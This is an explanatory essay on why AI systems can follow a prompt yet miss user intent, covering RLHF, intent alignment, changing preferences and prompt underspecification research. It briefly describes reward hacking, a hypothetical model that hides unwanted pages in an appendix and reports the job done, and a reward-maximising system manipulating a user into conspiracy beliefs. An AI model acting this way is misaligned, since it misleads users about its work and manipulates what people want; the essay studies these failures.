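# Why AI systems can follow a prompt and still miss what the user meant, and how this bears on superintelligence

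## How a language model turns a prompt into a response

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the response is complete. People use such models by writing a prompt, a text describing what they want. Prompts are often short and usually state only part of the user's purpose, so a model can return something that fits the words but misses the purpose. Some researchers argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would be dangerous if people gave it a badly specified goal. The everyday failure looks like a small version of that danger, but whether it is one depends on what causes it.

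Suppose an employee uploads a long report to a chatbot and types "Make this report shorter". She wants a page that her manager can read in two minutes, but she doesn't mention this in her prompt. If the model trims every paragraph by a fifth, the report will be shorter but still too long to be useful to her.

### What the model has to go on

The model receives more than those four words. A system prompt usually comes first, containing standing instructions that a developer places before the user's prompt. The developer of a business writing tool might use it to require formal English or to keep headings intact. Then come the earlier messages in the conversation, the report itself and, in products with a memory feature, notes from past sessions. All of this together is called the context. The model has access to the fact that the employee's manager is short of time if she mentioned it ten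 minutes ago, but not if she only thought it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, spells out so much partly because a model can use only what it can observe in the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation". The Spec therefore supplies defaults, which are best guesses for cases where neither the developer nor the user has stated a preference. It also ranks instructions by authority, so that developers work within OpenAI's rules and users work within the developer's. A revision in October 2026 added guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

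The model fills in whatever the context leaves open with habits from training. When the employee asks only for a shorter version, how much the model cuts, whether it keeps the tables and whether it changes the tone all depend on that training.

### Learning to predict text

The first stage of training a model is pre-training. The developer runs the model over a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that companies that want an assistant begin this way because predicting text accurately requires a model to learn many other things. For example, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. It also has to keep track of what each character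 wants and knows to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while he is secretly after the same job.

A model at this stage, called a base model, already holds a lot of information about human purposes. It may still do nothing useful with a request, because it continues the request as text, and in the documents it learned from, a request is often followed by something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives a well-known example. Researchers gave GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The output was a list of further requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, as saying that GPT-3 was "trying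 to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, that prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises. Similarly, "Make this report shorter" could be the first of an editor's comments, and "Add a table of contents" would then be a good prediction of the next line.

Even when a base model gives the right answer, it may keep writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

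A developer can partly fix this problem without further training by laying the input out as a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant. The request goes in the user's part and the model writes the assistant's, so the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Chat products still work this way underneath. Marks and colleagues propose that later training mostly refines the assistant character in that transcript, though they are unsure how fully this explains current assistants' behavior.

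### Learning from examples and ratings: InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, made the later stages standard practice. It addressed the mismatch shown in the moon-landing example, where predicting the next piece of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The researchers' stated aim was to train models to act "in accordance with the user's intention". This included explicit intentions, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as getting a truthful answer. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

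The training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and others written by the contractors. It teaches a model to answer requests.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers used to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single score. If response A scores *a* and response B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two.

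In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty discouraged large departures from the version trained on examples, because training for a higher score can produce responses that the reward model overrates. Training on human judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers had previously used it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries.

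Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI said the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data needed for pre-training, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, GPT-3 could already explain the moon landing but did not tend to treat the prompt as a request for an explanation.

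The people who judged the outputs had not written the prompts, so the experiment measured how well a response suits an attentive stranger's reading of a prompt, which can differ from what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer the intention behind each prompt as best they could, and conceded that the inference might differ from what the user had in mind. A contractor looking at "Make this report shorter" would know no more about the manager than the model did. Contractors also skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, which removed some of the cases where intention is hardest to infer. They agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, so the model had learned more than the tastes of one small team.

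InstructGPT also made plain mistakes. It accepted false premises, hedged on simple questions, and did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

### How current models differ

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes three methods that developers apply after pre-training: example answers, training on preferences (where RLHF belongs), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third method replaces the rater with a check, such as whether the model solved a mathematics problem correctly or whether its code passes its tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned to work through problems at length from rules that scored only the format and accuracy of its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls reinforcement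 learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

Training on checkable tasks has made models much better at many kinds of work, but it is less help to the employee with the report. A program can count the words on a page, but it can't establish that the page served a busy manager well. Models have to learn anything finer from preference training, where, as Lambert notes, the reward model is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Automatic checks and reward models both allow reward hacking, in which a model scores well without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

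Current assistants no longer make the moon-landing error. An assistant that receives "Make this report shorter" will produce a shorter report, but many versions are possible, and it may not choose the one the user wanted. Developers have raised their aims as models have improved. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, sets the goal of models going "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understanding human intentions and values. The company says that its models do not yet fully meet the Spec. In March it had given several reasons for such shortfalls, including that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

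### When the model can act

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending mail, over many steps. The model writes a command, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes the next command. This loop repeats until the model stops. Developers now train models directly for this. *PivotRL* (2026) describes a method for training agents on individual steps of a task. The training of a recent model, Nemotron-3-Super, included this method alongside separate training for reasoning and chat.

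When a chatbot misjudges the employee's request, she sees that the result is four pages long and writes a second prompt, which takes a minute. An agent with access to her files and mail might shorten the report, save the new version over the original and send it to the manager before she has seen it. A wrong guess at the start affects every later step, and some of those steps are hard to reverse. For this reason OpenAI wants its agents to fill in missing details on their own while keeping their actions proportionate to the objective and favouring reversible ones.

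An agent's context also fills up with text besides the prompt, which may include file contents, command results and standing instruction files that a team wrote months earlier for other work. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to review such material and avoid bloat. Adding text gives the model more evidence of what the user wants, but also more irrelevant material.

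### Four causes of a disappointing result

Suppose the employee gets back four pages that her manager will never read. Her request may have been underspecified, meaning that it left out information the model needed. If the context didn't mention the manager or the two minutes, four pages is a fair reading of "shorter". A more capable model would still lack that information and could only guess or ask.

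Another possibility is that the model misread the request. The employee had explained earlier in the conversation who the page was for, but the model cut adjectives anyway. A competent colleague with the same information would have understood the request.

Alternatively, the model may have tried to write a single page for a busy reader but lacked the ability, because it could not tell which findings mattered or could not condense them without getting the figures wrong. InstructGPT's trouble with combined constraints may have been this kind of failure.

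The remaining possibility is that the model did something despite evidence in its context that the user wouldn't want it. Suppose the employee had asked for one page, and the model moved the other three pages into an appendix and reported the job done. The context contained ample evidence that she would object. Describing the failure this way requires no view about whether a model has experiences or motives like a person's.

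Published lists of risks categorize these failures differently. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec put misunderstanding a task under "misaligned goals", with the example of a user who asks for a tidy desktop and loses all the files on it, and kept execution errors separate. The 2026 revision combines both in a single category of failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) prefers to keep them separate. This distinction has practical value because a developer who mistakes one cause for another will apply the wrong remedy. A more capable model may misread less and fail at fewer tasks, but it still has no access to facts that nobody supplied, and greater capability does not guarantee that it will act on the information it has.

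No one can tell from the four pages alone which cause produced them. To find out, someone has to check whether the context mentioned the manager, ask the model in a fresh conversation what a person in the employee's position would probably want, and then give it the full brief to see whether it can write the page.

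## Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

Calling the employee's four pages a failure assumes that the model should have served her purpose. The model succeeded if judged only by the words of her prompt, since the report did get shorter. A friend who cared about her career might apply another standard and want a longer version that kept the warnings she could point to if the project later went wrong.

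In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system might serve: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Researchers call a system aligned with one of these if it reliably serves it. Gabriel finds the first five insufficient and favours values, though he thinks they raise problems of their own.

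### Six things a system might serve

A system aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do. The problem is that it can take instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel gives the modern example of a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race.

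A system aligned with expressed intentions does what the user means. Trimming every paragraph of the employee's report follows her instruction, but only the one-page version fulfils her intention. In 2020, Gabriel thought aligning a system with intentions might require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Language models have since gained much of this knowledge from pre-training.

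Gabriel's other objections apply even to a system that understands people perfectly. An intention can be harmful, or it can rest on a mistake, as when the employee wants the section on costs removed because she wrongly believes that her manager has seen the figures. A system that works much faster than people will also face decisions about which nobody has formed an intention. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave incomplete and fill in as they go.

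Revealed preferences are the ones a person shows through behaviour. Suppose a man asks a news app for serious reporting every morning, then opens the celebrity stories. His clicks reveal a preference that conflicts with his expressed intention. Behaviour is easy to record, and economists have long studied how to infer preferences from it. But many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about what people would prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel also doubts that these preferences deserve authority. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. Some want to see other people fail. Others ask for little because long misfortune has taught them to expect little, a pattern the economist Amartya Sen described.

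These doubts matter for current systems because so much training depends on preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training on ratings and other signs of immediate satisfaction risks favouring instant gratification over long-term welfare. However, the case against using clicks as a target does not apply directly to the ratings in RLHF. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The rankings used to train InstructGPT, for example, recorded what the contractors considered a good answer more than what they wanted for themselves.

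Informed preferences are what a person would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. Suppose the employee always picks the longest draft, unaware that her manager stops reading after the first page. Her choices reveal a preference for length, but she would choose a one-page draft if she knew about the manager's habit. A system that aims to satisfy informed preferences therefore has to correct the preferences it observes, so it can't rely on observation alone. Gabriel, following David Hume, argues that informed preferences can still be immoral or imprudent, since someone can know all the facts and reason well about means, yet aim to harm others or himself.

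A person's interests are what is objectively best for them. Gabriel mentions someone who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, at the cost of his health and relationships. If this man asks for a counting schedule, and would still want one if he knew all the facts, a system serving his informed preferences would draw it up, while a system serving his interests would try to get him to stop counting. Gabriel thinks that people disagree about well-being less than one might expect, because most accept that it includes health, security, education and autonomy. But an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as when a theft benefits the thief. Appealing to interests also provides no rule for weighing one person's interests against another's, or for deciding whether future people and animals count.

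A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. If a user wants help padding an expense claim that nobody will check, a system serving his interests might agree, but one serving most people's values would refuse. Gabriel favours this target because principles can incorporate the other targets. For example, a system could follow the user's directions within limits, much as John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. It is difficult to decide which values to use and who has the right to choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice, and proposes treating values as the criteria people use in making choices, leaving out those that are merely instrumental. Researchers could then ask people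 about choices they have made.

Moving from instructions towards interests and values protects users from more of their own mistakes. It also gives the system more room to overrule them and makes its work harder to check. The employee can see at once whether a report is shorter, but would struggle to tell whether a system had judged her interests correctly.

### Trying and succeeding

Gabriel's list covers what a system should serve, but in 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining alignment by the system's motive. On his definition, an AI system is aligned with its operator, the person it works for, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment.

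Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. She may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know all of her employer's tastes. Teaching her more would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because her motive was already right. An honest misunderstanding is therefore a failure of knowledge or skill. Three of the four possible causes of the employee's disappointing report (missing information, misreading and lack of ability) are compatible with intent alignment. In the fourth case, the model that moved three pages into an appendix may have lacked it.

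Christiano separated trying to do the right thing from succeeding at it, partly because he expected the two problems to need different techniques. Greater knowledge helps an assistant that is trying to do the right thing avoid mistakes, but it does not redirect one that is working towards some other end, and may make it more dangerous. He therefore considered motive the more urgent problem.

Christiano also admitted that the definition is imprecise, since nobody is sure how to apply a word like "trying" to an AI system. He argued that a system need not be trying to do whatever its training rewarded, just as people don't try to maximise their reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it.

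"What the operator wants" can also mean two things. Suppose an assistant wants to get her employer whatever he wants, and buys apples because she believes he likes them, when in fact he prefers oranges. Christiano counts her as aligned. Now suppose a second assistant simply wants to buy oranges. She brings back the right fruit, but only because her goal happens to match her employer's. If he says next week that he no longer likes oranges, the first assistant will change her shopping list, but the second will have no reason to. Philosophers call the first assistant's desire *de dicto*, because it is about "what he wants" under that description, and the second's *de re*, because it is about the oranges themselves. One errand is not always enough to tell the two desires apart. Similarly, a model that has learned to aim for one-page summaries might please the employee for months and then fail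 her when she needs ten pages.

Many researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that one common meaning is task reliability, by which a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. By that standard, the assistant who bought apples was misaligned. The InstructGPT paper used the word similarly, describing models with untruthful or unhelpful outputs as not aligned with their users. Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one kind of alignment can set back another. For example, reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable, but people who worry about AI systems taking control may object because it also makes a badly motivated system more capable. Evidence that models carry out requests better is therefore evidence of task reliability,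 and any conclusion about their motives needs further argument.

Some of Christiano's readers objected that his definition classifies important problems as matters of competence, which makes them look minor. A system could sincerely try to help and still damage its operator's values, for instance by giving him persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. Christiano replied that he wanted to discuss such problems separately and did not think it obvious that alignment should take priority over them.

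### Requests that separate the targets

Suppose the employee who wants the cost section removed hopes her manager will approve the budget, but an email in the model's context shows that the manager is still waiting for the figures. Her instruction and immediate intention are to cut the section, but her informed preference is to keep it. Intent alignment supports telling her about the email, because she wants both the cut and the approval, and the model has reason to think she can't have both. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people hold wants at several levels, from passing urges through practical goals to lasting values, and that they often keep a goal while swapping one means of reaching it for another. Her goal is therefore probably a better guide than the means she named. But she may know something about the manager that the emails don't show,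 which is a reason to leave the final decision to her.

Now suppose she asks the model to rewrite the report so that a colleague takes the blame for her error. Her intention is clear and settled, and success might even be in her interest. A system that only tried to do what she wanted would help her. Intent alignment is therefore not a complete account of how a system should behave, and Christiano did not offer it as one. Values, in Gabriel's sense, would rule out the request, as would the ideal of a good assistant, the standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Such an assistant respects other people as well as the user. It might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to harm others. Developers' rules also limit what users can ask for.

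Herd, in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, distinguishes value alignment from what he calls personal intent alignment. A system is value aligned if its own goals match human values, whoever is giving it instructions. Personal intent alignment is alignment with a particular person's short-term wishes or instructions, which is narrower than Christiano's definition of intent alignment. Herd thinks personal intent alignment is easier to achieve, partly because an operator can correct the system or tell it to shut down. He concedes that it has a huge downside, because it leaves fallible and selfish people in charge.

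A change of mind is usually simple to handle. If the employee writes "Actually, make it two pages", the new request replaces the old one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. She made the first request to control the second, so an assistant that always followed her latest instruction would defeat its purpose. But if it always followed her earliest instruction, she could never change her mind. Telling the assistant to do what Alice wants doesn't resolve the conflict, because she wanted different things at different times.

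The problem gets worse when a system can influence what people come to want. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. In their model, showing him one scores −100 while he has his original preferences and +100 each time after he has changed. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that time, will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps.

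Aligning an AI system with a person's original preferences creates a different problem. A therapy chatbot built that way might keep encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each either allowed the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that, in many settings, the best action was to do nothing.

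### People who cannot yet say what they need

Alice knows what she wants at each moment, but librarians have long dealt with people who don't. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor drew on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists, mostly about requests from engineers and scientists. He described four stages in the development of a question. It begins as a need that the person may feel only as vague dissatisfaction, then becomes a conscious but rambling description, and then a clear statement. Finally, the person recasts it to suit what they think the library can deliver. Taylor called this last version the compromised need, and it is usually the one the librarian receives.

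One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the request became a search for information on rat repellents. Taylor observed that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it, so a skilled librarian asks about the purpose and works back from the stated question. He proposed treating an inquiry as a description of "an area of doubt", open to negotiation, instead of as a command. His evidence was qualitative and came from specialist libraries with highly motivated users, so it cannot show how common such requests are. Still, people probably make a similar compromise when they ask a chatbot for what they imagine it can do.

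Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, built on Taylor's work to criticise the search systems of their day. Those systems looked for the document that most closely matched the user's request. This assumes that users can specify what they need, but people often search because they lack the knowledge to do so. There is little reason to expect a request that reflects a gap in someone's knowledge to closely match a document that sets out what its author knows. Belkin and colleagues called the user's condition an anomalous state of knowledge (ASK). They proposed that systems should ask users to describe their problem, without requiring them to name its solution, and then revise the search as each exchange changed the user's understanding. In a design study with 35 people, they judged that ordinary matching suited only two, though the sample was small and the judgement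 was their own. They did not claim that precise requests never occur.

The same difficulty arises when people ask a model to create something. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and dislikes the formal draft she gets. The model asks what tone she would like, and she can't answer. A very emotional version feels like too much, and a toned-down one feels too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The model couldn't have uncovered this intention by asking at the start because she hadn't formed it yet.

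Kim and colleagues trained models with simulated users whose wishes run from broad to specific. A simulated user may start out knowing only that the poem should have an animal in it, and can't ask for a cat until a response mentions one or comes close enough. The model earns a point for each wish its response helps the user discover. This training improved discovery by around 10% over the best alternatives and shortened conversations by about a third. Telling a model to help users discover what they wanted, without the training, had mixed results. One model began to offer concrete options and improved, while another mainly asked questions and got worse. That contrast is partly a result of the design, because the researchers built simulated users who could not answer open questions about unformed wishes. A study with 75 real people is better evidence, and it found that they completed writing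 tasks faster and with greater satisfaction when they used the trained models.

The simulation also assumes that each user is already disposed towards certain results and never abandons a wish once she has found it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct their intentions during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they want. A user who likes the third draft may have discovered what she wanted all along, or seeing the draft may have made her want it.

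### Whether wants are stable enough to serve

Some critics conclude that "what the person wants" is too unstable to be a target. Kanwal and Tran review psychological evidence that preferences are indeed unstable. People plan to be patient, then reverse themselves when the tempting option is near. They favour a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Their preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Making a choice can itself increase a person's liking for the chosen option, especially if the initial preference was weak. If asking people what they want helps to create the answer, a system cannot simply discover it. What an organisation wants is even harder to determine, because its members want different things.

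The argument also holds that intent alignment does not stay separate from value alignment. Every instruction leaves something open, and the system has to settle it as the operator would wish. When her wishes conflict, it has to work out which of them she would endorse after reflection. If it does this thoroughly enough, it ends up serving her informed preferences or her values. One reader of Herd's essay therefore describes the two kinds of alignment as points on a continuum. Even so, they can require different actions, as when the employee insists on blaming her colleague and the system has to decide whether to defer to her.

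Herd replies that a system should target short-term wishes and instructions, which are easier to identify than a person's deepest values. He also suggests that a system's goal could be a pointer to someone else's goals. The system would then need only a good enough initial understanding of what the operator wants and a disposition to accept correction, rather than a complete description. This is close to Christiano's apple-buyer example. This approach deals with mistakes and changes of mind, but it does not settle what to do about Alice, whose two requests are both sincere.

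Carroll and colleagues offer a more modest response. They doubt that any definition of the best action will work when preferences change, but they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Alice's friends, for example, might remind her of her earlier request and then let her decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences as the target with the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better and who lets a person's values develop without manipulation. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it has guidance even when those preferences conflict. The drawback is that people must agree on what good assistance is, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide collectively.

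The objection is more serious for some requests than for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues press it hard against long-term personal assistants, but they accept that people usually know how to weigh competing considerations in narrow matters such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The employee's request is also narrow. Her wish for a page that her manager can read in two minutes will last the afternoon, and no change of wording would make her prefer four pages. If an assistant managed her diet, reading and friendships for ten years, the wishes it was supposed to serve would be less stable, and the assistant itself would have helped to shape them.

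## What a short prompt leaves out

One possible cause of the employee's disappointing report was underspecification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible".

Every prompt leaves some choices open, but only some of them are essential. The employee's prompt doesn't specify whether to use "but" or "however", or whether to keep the detailed findings. She would accept either word, but only one choice about the findings. A requirement is missing only if the rest of the context doesn't supply it either.

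### Underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness

A request is ambiguous if its words have more than one meaning. "Send the summary to the client with the figures" could mean sending the figures along with the summary, or sending the summary to whichever client has the figures. A request is vague if its words have no sharp boundary, as when a user asks for a short report. One page is short and eighty pages is not, but no rule sets the exact length at which a report stops being short.

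"Make this report shorter" has neither problem. Any version with fewer words is shorter, and nobody would misunderstand the sentence. It is still underspecified, because the employee left out a fact about her manager.

The three problems often occur together but need different fixes. Rewording the sentence removes an ambiguity, and a number such as "under 400 words" removes most vagueness. Neither necessarily supplies a missing requirement, so a version under 400 words could still leave out the recommendation that the manager has to approve.

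### Why people leave things out

Short requests usually work between people who share a background. If a manager said "Make this report shorter", a colleague who had sat through the manager's meetings would know what to cut. A language model lacks that background unless the context provides it.

Writing also takes effort. Suppose a full brief would take the employee three minutes to write, while correcting a bad first draft takes one. If the short prompt works six times out of ten, she spends an average of 24 seconds on corrections, so she is right not to write the brief. A full brief makes more sense if an agent will send the report before she sees it. It also makes more sense for developers. Yang and colleagues point out that a user's prompt only has to produce one satisfactory response, whereas a developer's prompt has to work for many people in situations the developer never saw.

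Many requirements go unnoticed until a response breaks them. Developers typically begin with a short prompt, look at some responses, and add an instruction whenever they see something they dislike. Yang and colleagues use a travel assistant to show what this method misses. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests only domestic trips won't think of it. The assistant may suggest a dangerous activity so rarely that the developer never sees it. A developer who doesn't check a map won't notice that the sights in an itinerary are hours apart.

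Users doing unfamiliar work also struggle to say what they want because they can't write down standards they don't yet have. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns people starting such work that they may not know what questions to ask or what a good result looks like.

### How one added phrase shifts the odds

A model that receives an underspecified prompt has to guess what the user meant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of all the people who would type "Make this report shorter" above a report like this one, 60% want a one-page summary, 30% want the same content in fewer words, and 10% want the appendices dropped. If the model has nothing else to go on, its best guess is the one-page summary, which will be right 60% of the time.

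If a model knows that six in ten people who send a prompt want a summary, and it must answer at once, its best choice is to write the summary. This will disappoint the other four. A more capable model would write a better summary, but it would still disappoint those four because they wanted something else.

Now suppose the employee adds "for my manager, who has two minutes". Bayes' rule gives the new chances:

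P(intention | phrase) = P(phrase | intention) × P(intention) / P(phrase)

Multiplying the original chance of each intention by the chance that someone with that intention would add the phrase, and then dividing each result by the total, gives new chances that add up to 1. Suppose half of the people who want a summary would add such a phrase, compared with one in ten of those who want the same content and one in twenty of those who want the appendices dropped.

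| Intention | Chance before | Chance of adding the phrase | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| Same content, fewer words | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Drop the appendices | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.335 | 1.00 |

The model's best guess is the same as before, but it is now right nine times out of ten. Only the ratios between the chances in the third column matter, so 5%, 1% and 0.5% would give the same result. The phrase doesn't mention summaries or pages, but it is informative because people who want a summary are much more likely to write it.

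A different phrase could change the guess. Suppose the employee had added "but keep every finding", which 2% of the first group, 40% of the second and 20% of the third would write. The chance that she wants a summary would fall to 0.08, and the chance that she wants the same content in fewer words would rise to 0.79.

Language models don't necessarily do this calculation, but it shows what the evidence supports. It also shows that a model can go wrong by giving the phrase too little weight or by starting from the wrong probabilities. For example, if training has given it a habit of light trimming, it will fail most of the people who send the bare prompt.

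Running a prompt again may not reveal that it left something out, because the model may make the same guess each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows this with short Python programming tasks. Models' programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent when the task description was underspecified, but on 50% to 73% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote were equivalent. Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the prompt was complete.

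### How often models guess correctly

Yang and colleagues measured how well models fill such gaps when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors in models' responses, keeping only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. A program or a second language model checked the responses, and the second model agreed with human checkers about 96% of the time.

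Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93 points. In 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, though this depended heavily on the kind of requirement. They reached that 98% standard for 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning about bad weather where it might affect a planned activity. Format conventions apply to almost every response, so training has many chances to instil them. A conditional requirement applies only in certain situations, which the model has to recognise unprompted.

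Developers did not seem to know which requirements they needed to state. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt omitted them, which suggests that much of what developers write is redundant. Only about 14% of the requirements from those prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole set.

A model that correctly guesses what a user left unstated may also stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce product descriptions that readers could skim. A developer who had relied on the old default would have had no written instruction asking for it and perhaps no test that caught the change.

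The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. o3-mini, the only reasoning model tested, guessed somewhat better than the others, and newer models may well do better still. But defaults continue to change. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists response length and literal instruction following among the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study also combined requirements that no single user had asked for together. One was that a code explanation include an analogy, which many readers wouldn't have missed. The study is better evidence of how predictable models' defaults are than of how often those defaults disappoint people.

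Other experiments show that the drop in performance depends on what is missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) covered mathematics, medical questions and coding, and found that well-specified prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 points. It concluded that models could not recover the missing information without the user. For example, if a medical question omits the patient's symptoms, a model cannot supply them from general knowledge.

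*AM-Bench* (2026) separates three kinds of missing or ambiguous information in tasks for agents: goals, background and constraints. Unclear goals reduced task completion by 57 points, partly because some agents stopped to request information. Unclear background led agents to use about 67,000 more tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) with no gain in success. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only two points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. This last problem is the hardest for a user to notice, because the agent appears to have finished the job.

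### What researchers left out

Research agents show the problem in detail because their users often ask about subjects they don't yet understand. These agents run a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers spent two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they revised the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

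In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information missing from the first. In 45% of these pairs, the first query lacked the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population. In 37% it lacked precise technical terms, and in 33% it lacked preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some first queries lacked more than one of these. The collection included only questions whose first answer had disappointed, so it shows what unsuccessful queries lacked but not how common they are. The sample was also small, at three people.

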